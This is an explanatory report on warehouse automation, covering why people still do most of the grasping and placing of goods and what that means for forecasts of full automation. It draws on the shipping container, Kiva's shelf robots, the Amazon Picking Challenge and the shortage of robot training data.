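# Physical handling as a bottleneck, and what it means for forecasts of full automation

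## What steps do goods pass through in a warehouse, and which still need human hands?

Warehouse automation is the use of machines and software to store, move, sort and handle goods in warehouses. Machines took over much of the moving, storing and sorting decades ago, but people still do most of the picking up and placing of individual objects, even in Amazon's highly mechanised warehouses. This remaining work also matters for forecasts of rapid growth driven by artificial intelligence (AI), which depend partly on what happens when machines do nearly everything in an economy except a few tasks that are hard to automate.

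Physical handling means grasping, lifting, placing or packing objects. It excludes carrying or sorting objects that are already in a standard container or on a conveyor, which is far easier for a machine. Much physical handling is also unstructured, meaning that the objects, their positions or the surroundings vary and aren't known in advance. Reaching into a bin for a phone case that has slid under a bag of dog treats is an unstructured task, unlike moving a thousand identical plastic crates along a belt.

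Most warehouses follow the same basic sequence. *Design and control of warehouse order picking* (De Koster, Le-Duc and Roodbergen, 2007), a review of the research literature, lists the main activities as receiving, putting away, picking, sorting and shipping. The middle steps are unusually demanding in an e-commerce warehouse, or fulfilment centre, because goods arrive in bulk and leave in ones and twos. The table divides the sequence into smaller steps and shows how a large, well-equipped site usually handles each one in 2026. Smaller warehouses use people for much more of the work.

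| Step | What happens | What varies | Who or what usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer unloading | Boxes or pallets come off the truck | Box size and weight, how the load has shifted | People; robots at some sites |
| Receiving | Staff check and record the goods, which then go into standard bins | Packaging, labels, damage | People, with scanners and conveyors |
| Stowing | Each item goes into a storage bin | Item shape, free space in the bin | People; robots at a few sites |
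| Storage | Goods wait for an order | Little | Machines or plain shelving |
| Transport | Shelves or bins travel to a workstation | Little | Machines |
| Picking | One specific item comes out of its bin | Shape, weight, position, neighbouring items | People; robot arms for some items |
| Packing | Items go into a box or wrapping | Number and mix of items | Machines for many single items, people for mixed orders |
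| Sorting | Parcels separate by destination | Parcel size, label position | Machines, with people clearing problems |
| Trailer loading | Parcels fill the outgoing truck | Parcel sizes, remaining space | People |

### One item's route through the building

Amazon's warehouse in Kent, Washington, is a useful example because it is heavily automated but still employs about 3,500 people. It opened in 2016 and can handle more than a million items a day. *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026), an article in the trade publication Supply Chain Dive based on a visit in July, follows the goods from the truck that delivers them to the truck that takes them away.

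Goods arrive at the dock, where staff unload packages from the truck onto a conveyor. A forklift can remove a whole pallet at once, but a floor-loaded trailer holds loose boxes stacked without pallets, so someone has to empty it box by box. Robots have started to do some of this work. The Economist's *New robots—smarter and faster—are taking over warehouses* reported in early 2022 that the logistics company DHL had placed the first order for Stretch, an unloading robot from Boston Dynamics. By June 2026, two other firms, Pickle Robot and Ambi Robotics, had connected a robot that unloads trailers to one that builds pallets, according to News Radio KOTA's *Warehouse robots move packages without human handoff* (2026).

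As part of receiving, staff update the inventory record and check for missing or damaged goods. Items then go into totes, which are open bins of a standard size, so a conveyor can carry a jar and a jumper in the same way. Robotics 24/7's *Amazon's Highly Automated Robotic Fulfillment Center* explains that Amazon's North Haven site stocks only items small enough for its conveyors and sorting machines. Bulkier products go to other warehouses. Even a very automated fulfilment centre therefore handles only a limited range of goods, selected to suit its machines.

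The next step is stowing, which means placing an incoming item into storage, often in a bin that already holds other items. At Kent, an employee takes goods out of a tote and finds room for them on a "pod", a tall shelving unit. Robots do some of this work elsewhere. QOSHE's *What will the robot jobs apocalypse look like?* (2026) describes a large robotic stowing system operating in Garner, North Carolina.

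The pods sit in a fenced area across four floors, and people mostly stay out of it. When an order arrives, a mobile robot called Hercules carries the right pod to a workstation. This is a goods-to-person system, in which machines bring shelves or bins to a stationary worker. The worker does the picking, which means taking a specific item out of storage to fill an order. A projector shines a light on the part of the pod where the item lies, and the worker finds it among the other items, grasps it and puts it in a tote. Amazon describes the same division of labour in its own account of its robots.

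Robots can carry entire shelving units across a warehouse because the units are uniform, while people still pick individual items, even ones as light as a tube of toothpaste. The Economist called picking and packing the toughest warehouse job to automate, since a fulfilment centre stocks tens of thousands of different items in many shapes, sizes and weights. Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with grip, since a robot also has to learn not to put potatoes on top of eggs.

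After picking, an order for one item can go to a machine that measures the item and cuts wrapping to fit. An order for several items goes to a person, who fits them together in a box while software recommends the box size and a dispenser supplies the tape. Fitting several items into one box is a less structured task than wrapping a single item of measurable size, because each order needs a different arrangement.

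Goods vary much less once they are packed in closed boxes. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026), drawing on a Business Insider visit to Amazon's site in Tracy, California, describes a robot arm called Robin that lifts finished parcels off a conveyor and sets them on small mobile robots for sorting. The site's manager estimates that one Robin does the work of roughly two to seven people sorting by hand. Robin grasps objects, so this is physical handling, but the task is easier because Robin handles parcels rather than their contents.

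Workers at the outbound dock again have to handle packages of different sizes. The manager of Amazon's Wilmington site in Delaware told WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots* that a robot takes a container of packages to the dock door, where an employee loads the truck. Tracy works similarly. The loader there has to arrange the mix of parcels so that little space is wasted, and Amazon is looking into automating this too. At Kent, people unload, stow, pick and pack the items in a mixed order, and they also move the finished parcel to the shipping dock.

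### Exceptions and speed

In the table, "machine" means a machine with people nearby to handle exceptions, which are events the robot cannot resolve alone, such as a dropped, damaged, jammed or ineligible item. At Tracy, staff step in for damaged products and wrong labels. At Kent, floor monitors restart stalled robots and clear obstructions from the fenced area. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon Robotics, described problems with the handling robots to Church (2026), in *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*. One robot squeezes yoghurt pouches too hard, and another takes a shampoo bottle off a shelf and ten more fall out. Tennis balls are a particular challenge.

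A low exception rate can still mean a lot of work. Suppose a site handles a million items a day and one in a hundred needs a person for two minutes. With these invented numbers, people would have to step in 10,000 times a day, which would take about 333 hours, or some 42 eight-hour shifts. A warehouse may therefore still need staff even if its robots succeed 99 percent of the time. The disruption also depends on what other work stops until someone arrives to clear a jam.

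The usual measure of speed is units per hour, the number of items a worker or robot handles successfully in an hour. A person's rate depends heavily on the equipment around them. De Koster and colleagues report averages of about 500 picks per hour in well-run "put systems", where bins of already retrieved small items come to a worker who distributes them among customer orders. They thought 1,000 feasible in newer designs. Someone who must walk between shelves for every item cannot match that rate. A fair comparison between robot and worker should therefore use the same station and a similar mix of goods, and subtract the human time spent on exceptions.

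### Where the labour goes

Picking has long been the most expensive step. De Koster and colleagues cite an estimate that it accounts for up to 55 percent of a warehouse's operating expense. *Order picking*, a reference page from the Erasmus Research Institute of Management, puts picking at up to 60 percent of all warehouse labour, citing a 1988 work.

Both numbers are old and mostly describe warehouses where the picker walks, though people often quote them as the cost of human hands. In 2007 de Koster and colleagues judged that manual systems in which pickers travel to low shelves made up over 80 percent of order-picking systems in Western Europe, and they noted that travel is often the largest part of a picker's time. Pickers also spend time searching and grasping. A goods-to-person system removes most of the walking, so at a site like Kent grasping should fill more of each picker's hour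 than it used to, while picking as a whole may well take a smaller share of the building's costs. The 55 percent figure helps explain why companies tried to automate picking first, but it is a poor guide to what a robot hand would save today.

A job is a bundle of tasks. A picker used to walk, search for an item, grasp it, check it and put it on a cart. Machines now do the walking and some of the searching, but the job title is the same. So a company can truthfully call a warehouse automated while people still pick every item in it. Fortune (2024) reported that more than 75 percent of Amazon's customer orders came from a facility with robots. That figure counts orders from any facility where robots do some of the work, which is often transport. By November 2026 Amazon had well over a million robots and roughly as many employees, according to *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With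 Humans* (Koetsier, 2026).

Industry scales can blur the same distinction. L.E.K. Consulting (2026) sorts warehouses into five levels, from fully manual to fully automated. A single level per building is useful for a sales forecast, but Kent would score near the top for transport and near the bottom for stowing, so an average would not describe either step accurately.

### Capability, cost and adoption

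"Can robots do this job?" tends to run together three thresholds that a technology may cross years apart.

The capability threshold is whether a machine can do the task at all. An answer has to specify which items the machine can handle, at what speed and with how many exceptions. Some of the companies in The Economist's 2022 article expected their robots to pick about 80 percent of their stock over the coming years. If they are right, the robots will cross the threshold for that share of the stock, and the companies will still need people to pick the rest.

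A machine meets the cost threshold when it does the task more cheaply than a person, counting purchase, maintenance and the staff who deal with exceptions. The threshold varies by site because wages and volumes differ. Picking machines already existed when de Koster and colleagues wrote their review, but most warehouses still employed people to pick. They found automated picking only in special cases, such as valuable, small or delicate items.

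A machine meets the adoption threshold when most sites use it. The best evidence by process comes from *2025 Automation Survey* (McCrea, 2025), a trade magazine's report on a survey of 139 people involved in buying warehouse equipment. Four percent had fully automated their picking and 31 percent had partly done so. Another 30 percent still picked by hand but intended to automate, and 33 percent worked mostly or fully by hand with no plans to change. The partly automated group probably includes many sites with goods-to-person systems where a person still handles every item.

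In that survey, 39 percent of respondents kept storage mostly or fully manual and had no plans to automate it, a higher share than for picking. Technical difficulty cannot explain this, since automated storage is a mature technology. But about half the respondents worked at sites with fewer than 100 employees, where an expensive storage machine may never pay for itself. The survey is also small, and its results swing suspiciously from year to year. The share reporting fully automated conveyance dropped from 26 percent to 9 percent in a year, and companies do not remove conveyors that quickly, so the mix of respondents probably changed. Kardex's *2026 Integrated Warehouse Systems Survey Report* goes further and describes most warehouses as still fully manual, but Kardex sells storage machines and has a reason to emphasize how many warehouses lack them.

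A working machine can also fail to spread inside the company that built it. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms. By late February 2026, Amazon had added a notice that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though the underlying technology would still be used in other projects. The notice gives no reason, so Amazon may have dropped Blue Jay because of its performance, its cost or something else.

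Forecasters often use different thresholds without saying so. In 2022 an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx told The Economist that robots would need ten to 15 years to become adept at picking and packing, or until about 2032 to 2037. That forecast is mainly about what robots will be able to do. Gartner (2026), a business research company, predicts that by 2030 half of new warehouses in developed markets will be designed so that human workers are optional. This prediction covers only the design of new buildings, so even if it is right, most goods could still pass through older warehouses full of people for years afterwards.

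Machines can carry a loaded shelving unit across a warehouse and sort the outgoing parcels, but people still do much of the lifting and placing in between. This may be partly because of the limits of robotics and partly because of what robots cost compared with wages, and the two explanations would imply very different timetables. Forecasts of full automation, the state in which machines can do every economically useful task more cheaply than people, depend on how long tasks like these will need human hands and how much they can limit the output of everything else in the meantime.

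## How were moving, storing and sorting automated so early?

Engineers automated moving, storing and sorting early because they could change the surroundings to suit simple machines. A machine that carries identical boxes along a marked route needs very little perception and almost no dexterity. Engineers therefore fixed the routes, kept people out of the way, and put mixed goods into standard, labelled containers so that the machines didn't have to deal with differences between the goods.

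The shipping container, the mobile shelf robot and the barcode sorter all depend on this approach. In all three cases, people handle the loose goods before and after the automated step.

### The shipping container

Before containers, dockworkers loaded most general cargo by hand. The U.S. Supreme Court described the routine in a 1980 ruling on a labour dispute. Trucks brought loose goods to the pier, where dockworkers took them off the tailgate piece by piece. They checked and sorted the goods, stacked them on pallets, drove them to the ship by forklift and lifted them into the hold with a sling or hook. Incoming cargo went through the same steps in reverse.

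This made ports the expensive part of a sea journey. Before containers, port costs made up almost half the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, in France, and the ocean crossing only about a quarter, according to a breakdown cited in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2013).

In April 1956 Malcolm McLean, a trucking entrepreneur, sent 58 containers from Port Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Railway companies had experimented with sealed boxes before the Second World War. McLean saw that the box would pay off only if cranes, ships, ports, trucks and trains all changed to fit it. The first purpose-built container crane went into service in 1959 and could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, whatever the box held. That is 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times what a gang of longshoremen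 averaged.

Shipping lines at first used containers of whatever size suited them, so their equipment often didn't match. In 1961 a US government agency, the Federal Maritime Board, set standard dimensions and offered construction subsidies only to container ships designed for them. International standards followed in 1964 and 1965, and container services across the Atlantic began in 1966. Bernhofen and colleagues calculate that the share of suitable British trade travelling in containers rose from 20 percent in 1967 to about 80 percent in 1973.

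They also compiled before-and-after figures for Britain and Europe from a 1972 study by the consultancy McKinsey:

| Measure | Loose cargo, 1965 | Containers, 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of dock labour | 1.7 tons per hour | 30 tons per hour |
| Insurance on Australia–Europe imports | £0.24 per ton | £0.04 per ton |
| Capital tied up in transit, Hamburg–Sydney | £2 per ton | £1 per ton |

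Dock labour became almost 18 times as productive in about six years. This excludes the hours spent filling and emptying containers away from the dock, so the labour saving over the whole journey must have been smaller. It was still large, because containers eliminated as many as a dozen handlings between the producer and the customer, though the first packing and the last unpacking remained.

Much of that work moved inland. The Fourth Circuit, a US appeals court, said that longshoremen at first packed and unpacked the container's wooden forerunners at the pier. Shipping companies later lent the boxes to shippers and others, who packed them elsewhere with their own labour. Some of this work went to consolidators, companies that combine several customers' goods into one load. The US Supreme Court noted when the dispute returned to it in 1985 that many consolidators had built their businesses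 on the container.

The longshoremen's union fought to get the packing back. After a long strike, it won rules in 1969 that reserved for its members some of the container packing and unpacking done within 50 miles of a port. Some of this was wasteful, since longshoremen could repeat work others had already done. About 80 percent of containers still crossed the pier unopened. The Federal Maritime Commission eventually barred shipping lines from applying the rules, and an appeals court upheld that decision, according to the Justice Department (1988).

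A modern warehouse dock has inherited some of this work, in the form of floor-loaded trailers and containers.

### Shelves that come to the worker

Mick Mountz founded Kiva Systems in 2003 after working at Webvan, an online grocer that had spent several hundred million dollars on a few highly automated warehouses. Webvan used carousels (shelves on a rotating track), but its costs were always too high for it to make money on its orders. Kiva used small robots to carry the shelves instead.

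*Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) explains why Kiva's warehouse robots were practical when robots for search and rescue were still far from cost-effective. Kiva's robots worked in a "controlled, known environment", which made them much simpler to design.

Installers placed markers on the floor, so a robot didn't have to recognise a room or build a map. *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Enright and Wurman, 2011) describes how the robot found the markers with cameras and estimated its position between them from its own movement.

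The shelving pods were standard units about three feet square. A robot drove underneath, raised the pod about two inches and carried it away, so it never had to touch a product. The software had a record of what was in each bin because workers scanned every item in and out.

People stood at stations around the edge of the storage area. This separation is still common, partly because fast robots can injure people. The Economist reported that Amazon staff who have to enter the robot area wear a vest that signals their presence, and nearby robots stop or take another route. Responding to a radio signal is much easier for the robots than predicting from a camera image where a person will step.

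The main benefit was less walking. Workers in a typical warehouse spend about three-quarters of their time walking and a quarter picking, according to *The Proving Grounds*, an article from the American engineering society ASME. If a system removed all the walking and changed nothing else, each worker could pick four times as much. Enright and Wurman, who worked for Kiva, reported a gain of two to three times. Some of the shortfall could be time spent waiting for pods, and some of the systems Kiva replaced probably involved less walking to begin with. At the office supplier Staples, for example, workers using Kiva filled orders at more than twice the rate of colleagues on an older conveyor system. In a three-month pilot at a candy warehouse, the gain was five to six times, but the picker there had previously driven a forklift to fetch each product.

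In Kiva's system, people filled and emptied the bins. The design delivered a new pod face to the worker every six seconds, which gave a baseline of 600 order lines an hour. (An order line is one product on an order, in any quantity.) To keep up, the worker had to find, grasp and place each item within those six seconds. Enright and Wurman wrote that in practice a worker might spend from four seconds to two minutes at a pod, depending on the products and the task.

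Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva for $775 million in 2012. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2024), Amazon's own account, ranks the purchase among the most important changes to its warehouses, where stowers and pickers had spent much of their time travelling. It also credits a redesigned algorithm with letting the robots and workers operate together efficiently at scale.

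A controlled environment takes work to maintain. Bruce Welty, whose company Quiet Logistics used Kiva robots, told ASME that his staff had to look after thousands of floor stickers and go into the robot area whenever a product fell off a shelf. Dust and grime could also stop a robot.

Engineers have since built mobile robots that need less of this preparation. When Amazon stopped selling Kiva's robots to other companies, start-ups such as Locus Robotics and 6 River Systems developed machines that use laser scanners and cameras to travel among people. Better and cheaper sensors made it possible to automate transport without rebuilding the surroundings, but rebuilding still has advantages. A co-founder of 6 River Systems told ASME that its robot was less efficient than Kiva's moving shelves, though it cut walking by at least half and did not require a rebuilt warehouse.

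People also make the robots' routes harder to plan. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) simulated warehouses in which robots have to stand still while a person loads them, sometimes blocking a narrow aisle. In some scenarios, standard planning programs completed less than 10 percent as many tasks as they did at their best. Human unpredictability caused trouble even though the simulated robots only had to move around.

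### Barcodes and sorters

A barcode lets a machine identify an object without recognising it. A scanner doesn't need to distinguish a cookbook from a novel if each has a printed number that points to a record in a database.

Wurman and colleagues describe how a large online bookshop of the time sorted orders. Pickers in different zones each filled a tote with books for several customers. A conveyor took the tote to a sorting machine, which had flat trays moving around a track. A worker lifted out the books and placed them on empty trays one at a time, barcode facing up. A scanner read each barcode, and the machine tipped the book into the right chute. Another worker separated the pile at the bottom into individual orders and packed them.

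The sorter did the routing, but the worker feeding it had to find each book, pick it up, locate the barcode and turn it towards the scanner. This work can limit the speed of the whole system. If three trays passed the loading point every second (10,800 an hour) and a worker could fill one every three seconds (1,200 an hour), the warehouse would need nine people to keep the trays full. The pickers upstream were slower still. Wurman and colleagues wrote that the claimed peak rates for the best automated systems for mixed goods were 200 to 400 order lines per picker per hour, and that most highly automated warehouses achieved somewhat less.

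Sorting has become more fully automated at the end of the warehouse process, after people have boxed the mixed items, because closed parcels are easier to feed into a sorter.

### Storage in bins

Some warehouses now apply the same idea by storing goods in standard bins and using robots to fetch them. Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells warehouse technology, stacks plastic crates 21 deep in a metal grid. Robots travel across the grid, pull out the crates and take them to picking stations. The Economist reported that the robots can gather the goods for a 50-item order in less than five minutes, while a person walking around a warehouse might need an hour. At the station, a worker takes the items out of the crates, scans them and puts them in a bag. The French company Exotec uses robots that climb shelving up to 12 metres high and bring down one crate at a time.

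These systems have grown with online shopping, which produces many small orders. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Omni-scale Learning-based Sequential Decision Framework* that totes are gradually replacing pallets as the main unit of storage and handling. The large warehouses they model have 20 to 70 robots and 50,000 to 75,000 storage locations, each for a tote about 60 centimetres long. Human pickers still retrieve the items.

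The standard unit has shrunk from a 20- or 40-foot container to a pallet and then to a tote that a person can carry. Smaller units let a machine bring the worker the right products with less searching. But the tote still holds loose items, and someone eventually has to take one out.

### Why has redesign not removed picking?

Redesign has removed some handling, even inside warehouses. In the bookshop example, workers grasped each book three times, at the shelf, at the sorter and during packing. Kiva's system let one worker take a book from a pod and put it straight into the customer's carton. Wurman and colleagues estimated that a bookshop shipping 100,000 boxes a day could do the work with 50 fewer employees. The example was hypothetical and came from a company selling the system, but the system did reduce repeated handling.

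Hagedorn, in *The Effect of Pallets and Unitization*, finds that pallets reduce unloading time and labour costs but can limit how much fits in a container, so an importer may need more containers for the same goods. Storage machines have come closest to complete success with uniform products. Wurman and colleagues give the example of CDs, which automated systems could store and retrieve at very high speeds.

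Most online retailers sell a much wider range. A typical Kiva customer stocked between 10,000 and 100,000 product types, and some stocked more. This variety doesn't complicate moving a shipping container, because nobody has to open it during the journey. But picking requires someone to open the standard unit and take out one particular item.

A retailer could put every item in its own standard holder, so that a robot only had to grasp the holder. But someone would first have to put each item in its holder, which would mostly move the handling from the picking station to the receiving dock. The holders would also take up space. It would make more sense to add them at the factory, where a production line produces the same item in the same position thousands of times.

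Manufacturers, however, need packaging that attracts shoppers, fits on a shop's shelves and suits the customer who opens it. Erik Nieves, the founder of Plus One Robotics, told ASME that even adding a promotional logo to a pack of batteries might stop a vision system from recognising it. Li and colleagues write that full automation would require standard shelving and uniform packaging, which would cost too much for most existing warehouses.

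The company that pays for a change may also not be the one that benefits. Parcel Industry's *Holistic Packaging* describes how workers in Asia, often paid less than $1 an hour, pack loose boxes into every available space in a shipping container. This keeps the shipping cost per box low, but the American company that receives the boxes pays $20 to $40 an hour for the labour to unload them. A shipper has little reason to use pallets unless the receiver pays for them or insists. Container sizes presented a similar problem, but a government could tie subsidies to a standard, and fairly few shipping lines could adopt it. A retailer would have to persuade thousands of suppliers, many of whom also sell to its competitors.

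Old buildings also slow automation. Welty spent more than $10 million on Kiva's system and had to configure his entire warehouse around it, an expense many companies cannot justify. But containers required expensive new infrastructure too, and the savings were large enough that London and Liverpool lost their dominant position to the new container ports at Tilbury and Felixstowe. The cost of rebuilding also does not explain why people still pick items by hand at Amazon's warehouse in Kent. It opened in 2016, four years after Amazon bought Kiva, so Amazon could design the building around its robots. Product variety and packaging therefore better explain why picking by hand has lasted in the most advanced warehouses, while the cost of rebuilding helps explain why people still walk between the shelves in so many others.

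## Why is it hard for a robot to pick up and place unfamiliar objects?

A robot arm in a car factory can repeat the same weld because every door panel arrives in the same position. An arm that picks from a storage bin has to identify the contents from a partial view, then grasp an item it may never have handled before. It also has to remove the item without crushing it or pulling other items onto the floor.

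Picking up and placing an object has roughly seven stages: seeing the object, choosing a grip, making contact, lifting, moving, releasing and confirming the result. If a robot succeeds at each stage 99 percent of the time, and failures at different stages are independent, it completes the sequence only about 93 percent of the time (0.99⁷). To reach 99 percent overall, it would need to succeed about 99.86 percent of the time at every stage.

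### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Amazon ran a public competition on this problem from 2015 to 2017. In the first year, each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 specified products off a Kiva shelving pod, all from a list of 25 that the teams had seen in advance. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, report that about half of the 26 teams scored nothing. The best robot handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16 percent of the time. They estimate that a person doing a harder version of the job handles about 400 an hour with very few errors.

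| Year | Winner | Winning score | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | RBO (Technical University of Berlin) | 148 of 190 | Picked 10 of 12 items, plus one wrong one |
| 2016 | Team Delft | Picking: 105 of 185; stowing: 214 of 246 | Picked 9 of 12 items, stowed 11 of 12 |
| 2017 | Team ACRV (Australia) | 272 | Stowed 14 of 16 items, then picked all 9 available items on its order |

The scores aren't comparable from year to year because the organisers kept making the task harder, for example by packing the bins more tightly in 2016. Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016), in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, found picking from the shelf much harder than stowing. A robot stowing items from a tote can start with whatever is on top, but to fill an order it needs one particular item, which may be behind another.

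In the 2017 competition, half the items were new to the teams, who first saw them 45 minutes before each run. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describes how the winning team photographed each new item in seven poses and retrained its vision software in the remaining time. The paper gives the robot's speed as about 120 picks an hour, counting failed attempts. In a 7.2-hour test, the robot made 863 attempts and 622 succeeded, or about 86 successful grasps an hour.

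Real warehouses are even harder than the 2015 competition, where the bins were lightly packed and competitors could skip awkward items. A human picker may face dozens of objects pressed together, and a retailer has to ship everything a customer ordered. A single Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different items (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, *Stow*, 2025), and their recorded sizes and weights are only approximate. Elastic bands across the front of each bin keep items from falling out, but the robot has to see past the bands and move them aside.

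Even the 25 familiar products varied in unexpected ways. Some of the rubber ducks arrived in plastic bags and some did not, and the crayon boxes came in two designs. The organisers let teams choose which version to use.

### What goes wrong during a grasp

The robot first has to find the object and tell where it ends and the next one begins. Many depth cameras project infrared light and measure what comes back, so they give poor readings on clear plastic, black surfaces and shiny packaging. Most of the sensors in 2015 failed on a pencil cup made of black wire mesh. Working out how a product is lying is also harder than recognising it. Team Delft's software identified the products almost flawlessly within 150 milliseconds, but reflections often left it with too little depth information to estimate an item's position.

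Robots also have trouble picking up items buried under others. When Amazon had about 750,000 robots, its Sparrow arm could take items from the top of a container but was not good at rummaging for a buried one, according to Warehouse Automation's *Why Robots Still Fall Short on Warehouse Complexity*.

Next the robot has to choose a grip. Amazon's Robin, an arm that sorts closed parcels, compares many possible points of contact and tries the most promising one it can reach without a collision. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on about 394,000 past picks to estimate each option's chance of success. Useful predictors included the parcel's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of suction cups that would touch it. In a comparison covering about 180,000 picks, the model raised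 the success rate from 95.0 to 96.2 percent, and Robin later achieved 98 percent over more than 200 million parcels.

A photograph alone was much less useful. Given one successful and one failed pick from near the centre of a parcel, a model using only colour images scored the successful one higher 57 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). Models that also used depth and details of the grip did so about 76 percent of the time.

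The scene changes when the robot touches an object. A bag folds, a bottle rolls, or the whole pile shifts. Team Delft's software treated contact as a collision to avoid, so it rejected many items that a person would have reached by brushing others aside. A robot may be unable to grip a book wedged between two others until something pushes or tilts it.

In an all-day test, Cartman, the 2017 winner, failed to get hold of the item 168 times. Faulty vision caused only 28 percent of these failures. Another object was in the way in 10 percent, and the item lay in a position that made it impossible to grasp in 7.5 percent. In the remaining 55 percent, the robot had identified the item correctly and could reach it, but the grasp still failed. However, the test used just 17 products, and one pair of scissors accounted for 40 percent of the failed grasps.

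A camera can estimate a parcel's size and material, but the robot can't tell how heavy the parcel is, or that all the weight is at one end, until it lifts it. It may then drop the parcel or bring a second one up with it. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar et al., 2025) gives the example of a tub of protein powder, which is both round and heavy. Moving an object puts more strain on the robot's grip. A book held by its front cover can fall open and hit the shelf on the way out.

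Releasing an item into a full bin is much harder than releasing it above an empty box. Hudson and colleagues found that their stowing robot dropped items mostly during placement, when an item caught on the bin's elastic bands or when squashed items beside it sprang back and pushed something out.

Finally, the robot has to check what it has done. Cartman's containers stood on scales, so the software could compare the change in weight with the expected weight of the item. The scales and other sensors let the robot recover from 231 of its 241 failures without help. The other ten failures included picking up a wrong item that weighed the same as the right one.

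### Suction, pinching and touch

Most working robots hold objects with suction cups or with two flat fingers that close like pliers. Suction needs only one accessible patch of surface, while a pinch gripper needs two opposite sides and room for its fingers. This made suction popular in the Picking Challenge. The 2015 winner used only suction, and half of the 14 teams without it said afterwards that they would add it. Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that soft shipping packages and suction grippers have evolved together.

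Suction works badly on mesh, gloves and other things that let air through. It can also crease a book or pull a box apart. Cartman therefore carried both a suction tool and fingers, and used the fingers for products that the team had marked as unsuitable for suction. Amazon's stowing robot holds items between two paddles with small built-in conveyor belts, so it can feed an item into a bin without pushing its whole hand inside. A thin aluminium plank pushes the other items aside.

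Neither design looks much like a human hand. Brooks, whose company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, says no one has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. But robots may not need them for most jobs. In the survey after the 2015 challenge, 15 of 25 teams agreed that human-like hands were not essential for the wide use of autonomous robots.

Touch may matter more than the shape of the hand. The gripper often blocks the camera's view at the moment of contact, and a camera can't measure pressure. Touch sensors can detect that an object has started to slip or that a soft pack is about to burst. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips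 are numbed, and she fumbles and takes about four times as long, although she can see as well as before. The videos show only one person handling a fiddly object, so they don't tell us how much touch would help a robot handle a box of crackers.

Robots already use simpler versions of touch. A pressure sensor can show whether a suction cup has sealed, and Amazon's stowing robot uses the force it measures while pushing to judge how far the items in a bin will give.

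### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this difference, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people do it slowly and notice the effort.

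The argument explains well why people underestimate physical work. Someone who takes a tube of toothpaste off a shelf doesn't notice any of the stages described above. Economists also cite the paradox when discussing which jobs machines will take last.

The paradox is less good at explaining which physical tasks are hard for machines. Vision is an ancient skill, yet Team Delft's software could already recognise known products almost perfectly in 2016. Walking is ancient too, and robots have learned to do it well in simulation. Evolution also can't explain why Robin copes with closed parcels while loose items remain difficult. So the paradox mostly describes a pattern, and the amount of training data available for each skill may explain more of it.

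### How large is the data gap?

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. There is no comparable record of what happens during physical contact, such as how hard each finger presses and when the object begins to slip. Robots also need data that links what their sensors detected to what their motors did.

Robots have far less training data than vision-language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material used to train a large vision-language model (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, 2025). The largest comparable robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, collected by people operating robots by remote control.

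The estimate assumes that an hour of robot data is worth about as much as an hour of reading, that a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and that data collection doesn't speed up. Goldberg wants it to speed up, and it already has. The robotics company Generalist trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, or about 31 years. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Generalist says GEN-0's 2026 successor, GEN-1, used half a million hours, or about 57 years. By Goldberg's measure, that cuts the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 can't do every task.

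No one knows how much data would be enough. Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026) reports on a panel where Peng Pai, a co-founder of the Chinese robotics company COWA, said that many of the industry's data targets are just converted from the amount of text used for language models. He argued that a robot could learn more from a single plastic bag at a busy market crossing than from 100 kilometres of empty road.

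Amazon's picking research also suggests that the type of data matters. Wang and colleagues found that vision models trained on general images predicted successful picks less accurately than a small model with features chosen by experts. Further training on images from Amazon's own robots reversed this, and 1 percent of those images was enough for most of the gain. The team still needed about 275,000 recorded picks to teach the model which grips worked.

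#### Could fleets, simulation and video fill it?

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay that responds to Goldberg's argument, works out a much shorter timetable. It sets a target of 2 trillion useful tokens, the small units of data on which such models train. A robot that produced ten a second would need more than 6,000 years without a break. The essay raises this to 70,000 years to allow for downtime and repetitive data, then divides it as follows:

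- 1,000 robots working at once reduce 70,000 years to 70.
- Ten years of simulation for every year of robot data reduce 70 years to 7.
- Ten years of human video for every year of robot data reduce 7 years to 0.7.

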